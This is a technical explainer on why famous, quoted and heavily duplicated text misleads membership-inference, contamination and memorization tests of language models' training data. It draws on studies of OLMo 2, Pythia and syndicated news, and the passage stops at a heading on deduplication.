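# Why famous and heavily duplicated text misleads tests of what a language model was trained on

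## What the tests measure and which texts cause trouble

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, its training data, which developers collect mostly from the web. Companies that sell access to such models seldom publish this data. Publishers want to know whether developers used a book without permission, researchers who compare models on exams want to know whether the data already contained the questions, and privacy auditors want to know whether a model reveals personal records. Computer scientists have built tests that try to answer these questions from the model's behaviour or, where the training data is public, by searching it. The tests go wrong in a recognisable way on famous passages, quotations and stock formulas because of what a language model computes.

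### Prediction, loss and perplexity

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), describes training as one exercise repeated over an enormous quantity of text. The model predicts the next token, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts the numbers inside the model to give that token a higher probability. Training therefore directly adjusts the model to make the training text easy to predict.

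Loss is the measure of how badly a prediction went. For a single token it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token, in units called nats. A token with probability 1 costs 0 nats, one with probability 0.5 costs 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 costs 4.61. The loss of a whole text is the average over its tokens:

loss = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

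Here n is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model assigned to a token based on the tokens before it. The example below uses the five-token text "The ship left at dawn" with invented probabilities.

| Token | Invented probability | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| ship | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| left | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| at | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| dawn | 0.25 | 1.39 |

The losses on the five tokens add up to about 11.5, an average of 2.3 nats per token, and "ship" contributes two fifths of the total. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, here 10, which means the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. For "Once upon a time there", with probabilities of 0.02, 0.90, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.30, also invented, the average loss is 1.05 and the perplexity is 2.9. The model is nearly certain of "upon", "a" and "time", but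 less sure of "there".

A toy example from Jurafsky and Martin shows where such low numbers come from. A language has three words, red, green and blue. A model that gives all three the same probability has a perplexity of 3 on the string "red red red red blue". A model trained on mostly red data, which gives red a probability of 0.8, has a perplexity of 1.89 on the same string. This can happen even if the string never occurred in the training data, as long as red was common there.

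The perplexities of two models are hard to compare if the models split text into tokens differently, because perplexity is based on an average over tokens. Researchers also use the term in different ways. *Noisy Neighbors* (Galli, Melis and Cucinotta, 2024) uses "perplexity" for the average that other researchers call loss.

### Members, non-members and false accusations

Membership inference means guessing, from how a model behaves on a text, whether that text was in its training data (a member) or not (a non-member). Wu and Cao (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, trace the idea to earlier work in genetics, where researchers showed that published summary statistics could reveal whether a particular person's genome was in the underlying database.

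The simplest version for language models, the loss test, classifies a text as a member if its loss is below a set threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the test correctly identifies, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly classifies as members. Loosening the threshold raises both rates. The AUC (area under the curve) summarizes this trade-off as the chance that the test scores a random member above a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1.0 is perfect.

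The AUC is convenient for comparing tests, but it is a poor guide to whether anyone should act on a single result, because it averages over thresholds that nobody would use in practice. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) showed this with an image classifier, a model that labels pictures. They trained it on 25,000 pictures and held out another 25,000. The loss test guessed membership correctly 60% of the time. But among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, which the test rates as the most likely members, it was right only 48% of the time, and at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it caught no members at all. It beat chance overall only because it could recognise non-members by their high loss. They also described a hypothetical test that identifies 0.1% of members with certainty and does no better than chance on the rest. Its AUC would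 be barely above 0.5, even though it would completely breach the privacy of the people it identified.

The false-positive rate matters most when a test result is used as an accusation. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, consider a writer who tells a judge that a company trained on her work and offers a test result as proof. She has to show that the false-positive rate, which here is the probability of wrongly accusing the company, is small. The researchers think she can never show this for a commercial model.

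Even a low false-positive rate can be too high, because most texts anyone might check are non-members. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, illustrated this with an experiment in which they knew which documents were members. They re-ran a late stage of the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They paired documents by source, length and difficulty, and flipped a coin to decide which of each pair went into the training data. Their test compared the resulting model with a second model trained on the same data without the inserted documents, an advantage no outsider has. The test reached an AUC of 0.767, and at a false-positive rate of 1% it identified 3.8% of the members.

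Suppose, as they do, that 0.2% of the candidate documents are members. Out of 100,000 candidates, 200 are members, and the test catches about 8 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 99,800, which is 998 documents, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged documents was in the training data. If half of the candidates are members, as in the balanced sets researchers often use to try out their methods, 79% of the documents flagged by the same test at the same threshold are members.

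### Three families of test

**Membership inference from loss** assumes that a model should have a lower loss on a sentence it has seen than on a comparable sentence it has not, as Nik Khah (2026) explains in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*. The test depends on the sentences being comparable. Wu and Cao point out that a well-trained model also predicts unseen text well, which raises false positives, and Galli and colleagues add that a threshold on loss alone can end up separating familiar kinds of text from unfamiliar kinds. When Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried five such tests on the Pythia models, whose training data is public, no test got an AUC above 0.6 on any kind of text except computer code from GitHub. Weak tests might have been part of the problem, so Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong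 Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran one that takes far more computation. It uses 128 extra models trained on different samples of the data to learn how each text scores when it is in the training data and when it is not. Under ordinary training conditions, its AUC still stayed below 0.7.

**Contamination checks** test whether a model's training data contains questions or answers from a benchmark, a standard set of questions that developers use to compare models. Jurafsky and Martin note that MMLU, a benchmark of 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, is on the web, and models train on web text, so a model's MMLU score may overstate what it can do. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, compare this to two students who both get 92% on an exam, one by working through it and the other by having the answer key.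 If the training data is public, an investigator can search it for runs of words that also appear in the benchmark, known as n-gram overlap. If the data is secret, the investigator has only the model's behaviour to go on, and Angulo and colleagues argue that the truthful entry for direct contamination is then often "unknown".

**Memorization audits** look for verbatim output. The auditor gives the model the beginning of a passage and compares what it generates with the real continuation. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) uses a strict definition, under which a continuation counts as extracted only if the model produces it exactly. Looser definitions allow near-copies. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) accepts them if they are long enough that memorization is by far the most likely explanation, though how long that is is a separate question. *Extracting memorized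 pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) adds that inferring memorization from such output is valid only for a sequence already known to be in the training data.

One family of tests cannot substitute for another. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how well their membership test identified a text and how easily that text could be extracted. A model can retain a statistical trace of a document even if it cannot reproduce any of the text.

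### Canonical, quoted and formulaic text

Canonical text is text that has been copied in full many times. The Gettysburg Address, for example, is short, out of copyright, and reproduced whole in textbooks, anthologies and museum pages. Suppose a textbook publisher tests a model on the page of its history book that reprints the speech. The model will predict the page easily and may recite it. This shows that the speech was somewhere in the training data, which was already clear, but it reveals almost nothing about whether the textbook was. Nik Khah counted exact matches in the main training corpus of the OLMo 2 models for twelve famous lines, from *Hamlet*, the Declaration of Independence, the King James psalter and elsewhere, and found a median of 1,192 copies. Sentences from the middle of well-known novels had medians in the tens.

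Quotations circulate apart from their source. The opening sentence of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, with the clocks striking thirteen, appears in reviews, school essays, lists of great first lines and social media posts. A developer could leave the novel out of the training data and still train on that sentence many times, so a test on the sentence cannot distinguish this developer from one who used the whole book. Quotations also change as people repeat them. Nik Khah altered a word or so in each of the twelve famous lines to make sentences that should not exist anywhere, but two turned out to be variants that people had actually written.

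Formulaic text is predictable even when it is new. No model has trained on a privacy notice drafted this morning, but once the notice begins "We take your privacy", the rest is easy to predict. The same is true of new exam questions written in a standard style, which Angulo and colleagues describe with the phrase "the item is new, but the template is not". Duan and colleagues found an extreme case in DM Mathematics, a collection of machine-generated school problems. On average, 73% of the seven-word runs in its non-members also occurred in the training data, and the loss test on the largest model did slightly worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.485.

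These categories overlap. The twenty-third psalm is canonical as a whole and quoted in pieces, and a software licence is formulaic when a lawyer adapts it and canonical when a programmer pastes it in unchanged. In practice, the categories differ in the mistake a tester is likely to make. With canonical text, the tester may name the wrong copy. With quoted text, the tester may name the source when the training data contained only an excerpt, and with formulaic text, the tester may report a copy when there was none.

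### Two questions that look like one

All three mistakes come from running together two questions: "is this easy to predict?" and "was this document in the training data?"

The two invented examples from earlier show that predictable text is not necessarily training text. Suppose "The ship left at dawn" comes from a sailor's diary that somebody transcribed and put online, and that a developer trained on once. Suppose "Once upon a time there" opens a bedtime story that a parent typed last night, long after training had finished. The diary is a member with a perplexity of 10, and the story is a non-member with a perplexity of 2.9. A loss test with its threshold anywhere between those values gets both wrong. The words "once upon a time" appeared in the training data many thousands of times, but the test was supposed to determine whether the story did, and it did not.

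Measurements on real models support both parts of the example. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, training on a document once lowered its loss by an average of 0.022 nats per token. For the diary, that would lower a perplexity of 10 to about 9.8, so a document can be in the training data and remain nearly as hard to predict as before. Nik Khah found thirteen sentences from well-known novels that do not appear as exact strings in the public index of the OLMo 2 corpus. The 1B model predicted them better than the sentences that did appear, with a median loss of 3.64 nats per token against 4.23, or a perplexity of 38 against 69. The sample is small, though, and because the novels are certainly in the corpus, the corpus may contain the same sentences with different quotation marks or line breaks, which an exact-match search would miss.

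## How many copies it takes before a model's loss shows exposure

Training on a document once usually lowers a model's loss on it too little to notice, but many of the texts people want to test appear in the training data many times. A tester therefore needs to know how many copies it takes before a low loss is useful evidence of exposure.

### Why repetition lowers loss

Each time a passage is repeated in training, the model's predictions for its tokens are corrected again, with larger corrections where the model was more wrong. For a token with probability p, the correction to the model's score for that token is proportional to 1 − p, which is 0.99 for a token at 0.01 and 0.05 for a token at 0.95. Repetition therefore lowers the loss most on words that were hard to guess. In the invented diary line "The ship left at dawn", "ship" had a probability of 0.01 and the whole line had a perplexity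 of 10. If repeated copies raised "ship" to 0.5 and changed nothing else, the average loss would fall from 2.3 to 1.5 nats, and the perplexity to 4.6.

The effect of each copy fades as the model trains on other text before the next one. Banaei and colleagues tracked documents they had inserted into a late stage of OLMo 2 1B's training (1B means a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model). For documents inserted in roughly the first sixth of that stage, at most 21% of the peak effect remained at the end. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on data into which they had inserted chosen passages a chosen number of times. A 1B model did not memorize the passages when they appeared only in the first quarter of its training. The same number of copies also had less effect in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion.

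Text can also be easy to predict when the training data contains no copies of it, if its parts are common. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) sorted sequences by their loss under Pythia-1.4B before any further training on them. The group with the lowest loss, roughly 0.1 nats per token or less, also shared the most eight-token runs with the Pile, the public corpus used to train the Pythia models.

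### What earlier studies found about duplication

The first large measurements used recitation instead of loss. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) prompted the GPT-Neo models, which were also trained on the Pile, with the beginnings of sequences from that corpus. They counted a sequence as memorized if the model produced the next 50 tokens exactly. The share of memorized sequences rose linearly with the logarithm of the copy count, which ranged from 2 to about 900. It also rose with model size, by 19 percentage points for a tenfold larger model, and with prompt length. The largest model, with 6 billion parameters, completed 33% of the sequences after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token prompt.

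Some of those sequences might have been easy for any model to complete. To check, they gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on different web text. It completed about 6%, against 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, and most of what it got right was number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. Predictability also obscured the relation between copy count and performance in T5, a model family that fills in deleted words. T5 did better on sequences with 138 to 158 copies than on sequences with 159 to 196, because the less duplicated group consisted mostly of blank space.

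Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, studied text that models generate without a prompt from the training data. The models generated a sequence with ten copies in the data about a thousand times as often as a sequence with one. The paper then tested three membership scores on the generated text. The AUC was close to 0.5, or chance, for sequences that appeared once in the training data, and reached 0.90 for heavily duplicated ones. The scores still carried some signal for single-copy sequences. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the best score caught about 10% of them, compared with up to 60% of the heavily duplicated ones. But the test covered only text that the model had generated, which is an unusual sample of its training data.

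There were also reports of models reciting text that occurred only once. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) examined the rarest 6% of the sequences that a Pythia model had apparently memorized, and found that most were less rare than they seemed. More than half were templates whose variable part was usually in the prompt, and about a fifth had other copies in the data that a string search had missed because their spacing, punctuation or wording differed. Most of the rest followed a pattern such as a run of numbers. When they inserted new 256-token sequences into the training data once, the 6.9B model could recite at most about 12 tokens of them.

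### Counting copies exactly

A loss test can detect exposure to a text even when the model hasn't memorized it well enough to recite 50 tokens. Nik Khah measured how this effect on loss depends on the number of copies. A public index called infini-gram counts how many times any exact string occurs in the training corpus of OLMo 2 or Pythia, so exposure can be measured as a number of copies instead of a yes-or-no label.

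The sentences came from the middle of six public-domain novels, including *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby Dick* and *Dracula*. They were 10 to 16 words long, because longer spans often include a formatting difference between editions. A 140-word paragraph usually returns no matches, even though the corpus certainly contains the book. Nik Khah skipped the first and last tenth of each novel because an early attempt with famous opening lines reached an AUC of 0.90 on loss alone, which was too high to detect any other effect. Most of the non-members were real sentences with one word changed to a near-synonym, such as "house" to "cottage", and Nik Khah kept an edit only if the index found no copies of it.

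The loss test on OLMo 2 1B reached an AUC of 0.60 on 162 ordinary sentences and 115 non-members. The table breaks this down by copy count and adds the twelve famous lines, with one-word edits of those lines as the non-members.

| Members | Copies in the OLMo 2 corpus | AUC of the loss test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentences | 1 to 9 | 0.66 |
| Ordinary sentences | 10 to 99 | 0.59 |
| Ordinary sentences | 100 to 999 | 0.57 |
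| Famous lines | median 1,192 | 0.83 |

Ordinary sentences with several hundred copies looked no more like members than those with five. The scores fall from the first row to the third, by less than the noise, whereas they should rise if more copies lowered the loss. The non-members include the thirteen untouched sentences with no match in the index, but leaving those out raises each score by about 0.03 and does not change the order.

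### Reading one sentence through two models

All of these scores compare different sentences, which differ in many ways besides their copy counts. To avoid this problem, Nik Khah held the sentence fixed and varied the exposure, running each sentence through both an OLMo 2 model and a Pythia model of about the same size.

This works because an ordinary sentence's copy counts in the two corpora are only weakly related. Across 747 such sentences, the rank correlation between the counts was 0.15, where 1 means both counts put the sentences in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. A typical sentence from the middle of *Moby Dick* occurred about a hundred times in the OLMo 2 corpus and ten times in the Pile, while one from the *Sherlock Holmes* stories occurred five times in OLMo 2 and fourteen in the Pile.

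A simple model of the loss shows what the comparison removes. Let Q be how hard the sentence is for any model, A and B how hard OLMo 2 and Pythia find the style of that particular book, and k the effect of copies:

OLMo 2 loss = Q + A − k × ln(copies in the OLMo 2 corpus)

Pythia loss = Q + B − k × ln(copies in the Pile)

Subtracting one line from the other removes Q, along with everything about the sentence that affects both families equally, including its length, topic and quality of writing. This leaves (A − B) minus k times the difference in log copies. The A − B term is a problem because if OLMo 2 predicts Melville better than Pythia does, and the OLMo 2 corpus also holds more Melville, the result looks like memory when it is only familiarity with his style. Nik Khah therefore compared each sentence only with others from the same novel, which removes A − B as well. The remaining difference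 that could matter is how the two families split text into tokens.

If copies lower the loss, the correlation between the difference in exposure and the difference in loss should be negative. It was −0.084 for the 7B pair, and when Nik Khah shuffled the losses at random within each book, a correlation that strong came up 1.6% of the time (p = 0.016). For the 13B pair it was −0.065 (p = 0.067). Squaring −0.084 gives 0.007, so at these counts the difference in exposure accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the loss difference. The effect is probably real, but it is too small for a tester to use on a single sentence.

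When the comparison treated each novel as a single point, the correlation was −0.94 for the 7B pair, which could easily have been misreported as memorization. If memorization were the cause, the correlation should be stronger in the larger models, but the estimate for the 13B pair was only −0.49. With only six books, the estimates are so uncertain that this rules out very little. Nik Khah leans towards a difference in "taste" between the two model families but doesn't claim to have shown it.

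### Two ways that controls create apparent membership

The non-members in a test serve as controls, since their scores show what predictability alone can produce. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens without them. An earlier method counted a sentence as memorized if a computer search could find a short enough prompt that made the model output it. Hockey player Wayne Gretzky's much-quoted line about missing every shot you don't take counts as memorized under this method. Cooper and colleagues reproduced that result on Llama 2 13B, then got the same result with a remark that basketball player Jalen Brunson made in the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training had ended. The model may well have memorized the Gretzky line, but the method cannot show that it did.

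Controls do not solve the problem if they differ from the members in some other way, as they often do when researchers collect them from a later date or another source. A one-word edit seems to solve this, because it has the same author, the same book and nearly the same length as the original, and a search of the index shows that the corpus does not contain it. Nik Khah built 92 such pairs from the ordinary sentences and compared the losses. The original had the lower loss in at least 92% of the pairs at every model size, by a median of about 0.4 nats per token. Over a fifteen-token sentence that adds up to 6 nats, which makes the original roughly 400 times as probable as the edit.

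The gap in loss between the originals and their altered versions does not look like memory once the pairs are sorted by copy count. At 1B and 7B, the gap was the same, within noise, for originals with a handful of copies and originals with hundreds. At 13B it rose from 0.33 to 0.57 nats, with overlapping intervals. Every token before the changed word has the same probability in both versions, so the gap comes from the new word and whatever follows it. For example, Jane Austen wrote "quite a week", and a model trained on a lot of English gives the slightly odd "rather a week" a lower probability whether or not it trained on her sentence.

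A test based on whether the original has the lower loss in each pair would be right more than nine times in ten on these sentences, where the plain loss test has an AUC of 0.60. It would look like an excellent membership detector, but it should also do well on sentences from an unpublished manuscript, because its author chose those words too.

The result depends on the kind of control too. Nik Khah also wrote twelve plain modern sentences similar in length to the twelve famous lines. With the same members, the loss test on OLMo 2 1B had an AUC of 0.83 against the one-word edits and 0.94 against these new sentences. The median losses show why when compared with those of the ordinary sentences from the novels.

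| Text | In the OLMo 2 corpus? | Median loss (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous lines | yes | 1.90 | 6.7 |
| Famous lines with one word changed | no | 2.69 | 14.7 |
| Newly written modern prose | no | 3.57 | 35.5 |
| Ordinary sentences from novels | yes | 4.23 | 69 |
| Ordinary sentences with one word changed | no | 4.50 | 90 |

The edits keep nearly all of a famous line, so they also keep some of its predictability. The new sentences share nothing with the famous lines and differ from them in style. With so few sentences, Nik Khah could not say which of those differences accounts for the extra 0.11 of AUC, and the intervals around the two scores overlap.

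The lower half of the table shows a more serious problem for setting a threshold on loss. Ordinary sentences that the model certainly trained on were harder to predict than the new sentences Nik Khah wrote in modern prose. A threshold loose enough to catch half of the ordinary training sentences would wrongly flag at least half of the new sentences and at least half of the altered famous lines. If Nik Khah had tested the ordinary sentences against the new ones, the loss test would probably have done worse than chance.

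### Faint where exposure varies, strong where fame does

Nik Khah combines these results into an argument called the pincer. Loss becomes a strong sign of membership only somewhere around a thousand copies, and the literary sentences with that many copies are the famous ones, which are common in both corpora. The ratio between the two corpora's copy counts varied 27-fold for ordinary sentences but only sixfold for the twelve famous lines, all of which were more common in the OLMo 2 corpus. No famous line was very common in one model family's corpus and rare in the other's. Comparing the two models therefore can't show how much of the low loss comes from the copies and how much from whatever else makes a famous line easy to predict. At lower counts the corpora differ more, but exposure has almost no visible effect on the loss.

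One reason for caution is that the study has only twelve famous lines. The AUC compares each of them with ten controls, which makes 120 comparisons, so replacing a single line could move the score by as much as 0.08. Nik Khah gives a 95% interval of 0.65 to 0.98. The famous lines also differ in kind from the ordinary sentences, since only some of them come from novels. The study has no ordinary prose with a thousand copies, so "about a thousand" is where its data switch from ordinary sentences to famous lines, and the true turning point for either could be elsewhere.

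All of the text is English, most of it from six old novels, and the sentences are short, which gives a test fewer tokens to average over than a longer text would. When Banaei and colleagues inserted whole scientific papers up to 32 times, the effect on loss grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies, and a test began to catch most members at a 1% false-positive rate somewhere between four and eight copies. If 0.023 nats for one copy scales up in proportion, 32 copies would lower the loss by about 0.7 nats and halve the perplexity, which is far from a flat line up to 999 copies. But their experiment had a nearly identical model to compare against, and it inserted the copies during a short final stage of training, so there was little later training to weaken the effect.

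The index also undercounts copies, because it finds only exact matches, missing copies with different formatting, and does not cover the last stage of OLMo 2's training. A sentence listed with five copies may have had fifty. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that such near-duplicates can raise a text's membership score too. Errors in the counts make the bands in the first table harder to tell apart and pull the two-model correlation towards zero, so the real effect of exposure is likely somewhat stronger than −0.084 suggests.

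The finding that the trace does not grow from 7B to 13B may be an artefact of rounding. To fit the 13B models on one graphics card, Nik Khah ran them in 8-bit arithmetic, which rounds the numbers inside the model more coarsely than the half precision used at 7B. The coarser rounding adds noise, which weakens correlations.

Other results from the same study suggest that model size does matter. On the famous lines, the gap between original and edit was 0.550 nats at 1B, 0.787 at 7B and 0.932 at 13B, and 8-bit arithmetic cannot explain the growth from 1B to 7B. When Nik Khah pooled the famous and ordinary pairs, the gap rose with copy count at 13B (rank correlation 0.206, p = 0.039) but not at 1B or 7B. All three models were tested on the same lines, so fame alone cannot explain why only the largest showed the effect. Nik Khah calls this the "first crack" in the argument, but the evidence is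 weak, because with three models tested, one p-value of 0.039 is not far from what chance would produce. The result is consistent with the earlier finding by Carlini and colleagues that larger models memorize more.

Nik Khah lists three experiments that would break the pincer, including inserting chosen text into the training data, which needs a whole training run. Wei and colleagues had already done this in 2025, and their work poses a stronger challenge to the study. They took 1,000-character passages from little-read books on Project Gutenberg, removed overlapping documents from the corpus, and decided at random which passages to insert and how often. They trained on 500 billion tokens and ran the loss test, using the passages they had left out as non-members. OLMo 2 1B trained on about 4 trillion tokens, eight times as many. If the number of copies relative to corpus size is what matters,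 as their comparison of corpus sizes suggests, a passage would need eight times as many copies in the OLMo 2 corpus to have the same effect.

| Copies inserted (per 500 billion tokens) | Same rate in 4 trillion tokens | AUC, 1B model | AUC, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.520 | 0.539 |
| 4 | 32 | 0.504 | 0.556 |
| 16 | 128 | 0.552 | 0.732 |
| 64 | 512 | 0.730 | 0.996 |
| 256 | 2,048 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

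The 1B column agrees surprisingly well with Nik Khah's results for OLMo 2 1B, which were close to chance up to a few hundred copies and strong in the low thousands. The comparison is rough, because the passages are more than ten times as long as Nik Khah's sentences. An 8B model with none of the passages in its training data scored between 0.49 and 0.55 on the same groups, so the heavily repeated passages were not simply easier to begin with. Passages from popular books scored only slightly higher than the others at 8B and no higher at 1B, although a random page of a popular book is not the same as a famous line.

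Copies alone can therefore make an obscure passage easy to recognise, and a larger model needs fewer of them. The pincer describes what a tester can learn from text already on the web, where nobody assigned the copy counts at random. It does not show that exposure has no effect on loss. The thousand or so copies of a famous line probably explain much of its low loss.

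## When a copy was in the training data but the tested document was not

The number of copies of a text in the training data doesn't show whether a particular document was included, which is usually what the person ordering a test wants to know. Suppose a regional newspaper buys a story from a news agency, rewrites the headline and two sentences, and publishes it online. A developer leaves that newspaper out of its training data but trains on a dozen other papers that ran the same story. When the newspaper's lawyers test the model on their page, the loss is low. The model did train on nearly all of those words, but they came from the other papers' pages.

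### Text that members and non-members share

In 2024, Duan and colleagues measured how common such overlap is. They took their non-members from the part of the Pile that its creators had set aside for testing. The creators had already checked it for whole documents that also appeared in the training part, and Duan and colleagues removed further duplicates. They then measured the share of each non-member's seven-word sequences that also occurred in the training part. The average was 32.5% for Wikipedia articles, 39.3% for arXiv papers, 41.0% for medical papers from PubMed Central, 62.3% for court opinions and 76.9% for code from GitHub. Duan and colleagues attributed the overlap to quotations, common phrasing and the conventions of each field.

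Overlap between non-members and the training data makes membership harder to detect. Keeping only non-members with at most 20% overlap raised the AUC of the loss test on the largest Pythia model from 0.527 to 0.787 for arXiv papers and from 0.506 to 0.780 for medical papers. Not all of that rise is better detection, because non-members chosen this way are also a different kind of text. Choosing non-members by date has a similar effect. Wikipedia articles written after August 2023 had an average overlap of 13.9%, and the loss test reached an AUC of 0.680 against them.

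Duan and colleagues also questioned whether tests should look for exact membership. If a model has trained on the sentence "Product launch in Q2, 2025", a company worried about leaks will care just as much about "Q2 2025 release". But the tests they tried did not treat near-copies as members. The researchers replaced 5% of the tokens in some members with words of similar meaning and set the loss threshold to flag 10% of ordinary non-members. It flagged only about 2.5% of the altered members, so a lightly edited training document was less likely to be flagged than a document the model had never trained on.

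The explanation is probably the same as for Nik Khah's one-word edits, where the substituted word was often slightly odd. A newspaper editor trimming an agency story chooses words that fit, so near-duplicates written by people may not behave this way.

### What a near-copy is worth

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much a near-copy in the training data adds to a model's memory of the original. They generated 100-token passages, continued pretraining four small open models on data containing those passages, and ran membership tests. In some runs the data repeated a passage exactly, and in others it contained the passage once along with altered versions. They compared the AUCs to work out how many exact copies an altered version was equivalent to.

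A version with 10 of its 100 tokens replaced had 0.60 to 0.65 of the effect of an exact copy in the models with reported figures. A version with half its tokens replaced still had 0.13 to 0.19 of the effect. When a passage was cut into 20-token pieces with ten random tokens between them, each altered version had 0.70 of the effect. Whether the replacement words preserved the meaning made little difference, so the effect depends mostly on how many tokens the two texts share.

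Near-copies are also more common than exact ones. Shilov and colleagues searched SlimPajama, a training corpus whose creators had already removed duplicate documents. A sequence with 1,000 exact copies had on average about 3,000 more versions that differed in a tenth of their tokens. If each of those counts as 0.6 of an exact copy, they add the equivalent of 1,800 exact copies, and an index that finds only exact matches would count little more than a third of the exposure. *Mosaic Memory*, an earlier paper by Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), reports that almost 30% of the repeated sequences in the Pile had a near-copy with at most four tokens replaced.

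Their models always trained on the original at least once, so these experiments don't cover the newspaper's case, where the data contains only near-copies.

### Four worlds and one false-positive rate

Liu and colleagues designed an audit around cases where the training data contained a copy of the tested document but not the document itself. They call the tested document the exact record and its near-duplicates its family. The training data may contain both, only one, or neither, which gives four possible worlds.

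| World | Exact record in training data? | Near-duplicate in training data? | In the newspaper example |
|---|---|---|---|
| H₀₀ | no | no | The developer never used the story |
| H₁₀ | yes | no | The developer used only this newspaper's page |
| H₀₁ | no | yes | The developer used only other papers' versions |
| H₁₁ | yes | yes | The developer used this page and others |

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, the claim that the evidence has to overturn. In membership inference, the null hypothesis is that the record was not in the training data. An auditor calibrates the test by choosing a threshold that absent records rarely cross, usually with records that have no relatives in the training data (H₀₀). But the record is also absent in H₀₁, where the training data does contain a relative. The null hypothesis is therefore composite, meaning it covers more than one state of the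 world, and a threshold that works in one may fail in the other.

Let P₀₀ be the share of absent records that the test flags when the training data contains no near-duplicate, and P₀₁ the share it flags when there is one. Let π be the proportion of absent records that have a near-duplicate in the data. The test meets the first kind of absent record with frequency 1 − π and the second with frequency π, so

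false-positive rate in use = (1 − π) × P₀₀ + π × P₀₁

Calibration sets P₀₀ but does not limit P₀₁. If P₀₀ is 1%, P₀₁ is 99.7% (the rate Liu and colleagues measured on news stories) and π is 10%, the overall false-positive rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 99.7%, or about 10.9%. An auditor who reported 1% would understate it by a factor of eleven. Even if only 1% of absent records have a near-duplicate in the training data, the rate doubles from 1% to about 2%.

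A π of 10% is plausible for news. Liu and colleagues sampled 40,000 passages from CC-News, a public collection of news articles, and found 1,726 families after removing exact duplicates. Each family has at least two members, so at least 8.6% of the passages had a close relative within the sample, and a full training corpus would contain more relatives. For canonical text, π is practically 1. Every edition of the Gettysburg Address has relatives in any large web corpus, so the false-positive rate for a claim about one particular edition is P₀₁.

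### The experiment on syndicated news

To measure P₀₁, Liu and colleagues chose 200 CC-News passages of 256 tokens that had natural near-duplicates, mostly the same story in another outlet. As controls, they used 100 passages with no near-duplicate. They scored the similarity of two passages by dividing the number of distinct five-token runs found in both by the number found in either, and counted a score of 0.5 or above as a near-duplicate. For the median passage, the closest match scored 0.89, about what three scattered one-word changes in 256 tokens would produce.

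They then fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B 128 times, each time continuing to train the finished model on a small new dataset. The data contained none of the near-duplicates in 64 of the runs and all of them in the other 64. In every run they randomly chose which of the exact records to include, so any stories already in Pythia's pretraining data would affect members and non-members equally. Their test, LiRA, compares a record's loss with its losses in models that trained on it and models that did not. They set the thresholds on one group of models and measured the errors on another.

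Without near-duplicates, the test worked almost perfectly. A positive result was about 62 times as likely for a record in the training data as for one that was absent (a likelihood ratio of 62). Someone who thought membership was 50% likely before the test would think it 98% likely after a positive result. With near-duplicates in the training data, the same test at the same nominal 1% false-positive rate flagged 99.7% of the absent records. The likelihood ratio fell to 1, so a positive result gave no evidence about membership.

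That figure comes from setting a separate threshold for each record. With one threshold for all of them, the test flagged 61% of the absent records at a nominal 1% and 88% at a nominal 5%. Liu and colleagues varied the experiment in several ways at the 5% setting.

| Variation | Absent records flagged (nominal 5%) |
|---|---|
| Records with no near-duplicate (control) | 1.2% |
| Main experiment, one threshold for all records | 88% |
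| Repeat of the experiment | 98% |
| Score based on the least predictable fifth of the tokens | 97% |
| Score that compares a text with paraphrases of itself | 58% |
| Another model, Qwen3.5-2B, with a lighter form of fine-tuning | 37% |
| Closest near-duplicates removed and models retrained | 92% to 99% |
| Near-duplicates replaced by paraphrases | 10% |

The control row rules out a badly set threshold as the cause. But the rate depends on the model and the method, and the spread from 37% to 98% is a reason not to assume that 99.7% applies in other settings. A second experiment used GPT-2, an older and smaller model, and Wikipedia passages from a dataset called WikiText-103. With a threshold meant to flag 1% of absent records, near-duplicates raised the share flagged from 1.4% to 81%. The share flagged with near-duplicates ranged from about 28% to 85% across different retraining set-ups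 on the same dataset.

### Deduplication and paraphrase

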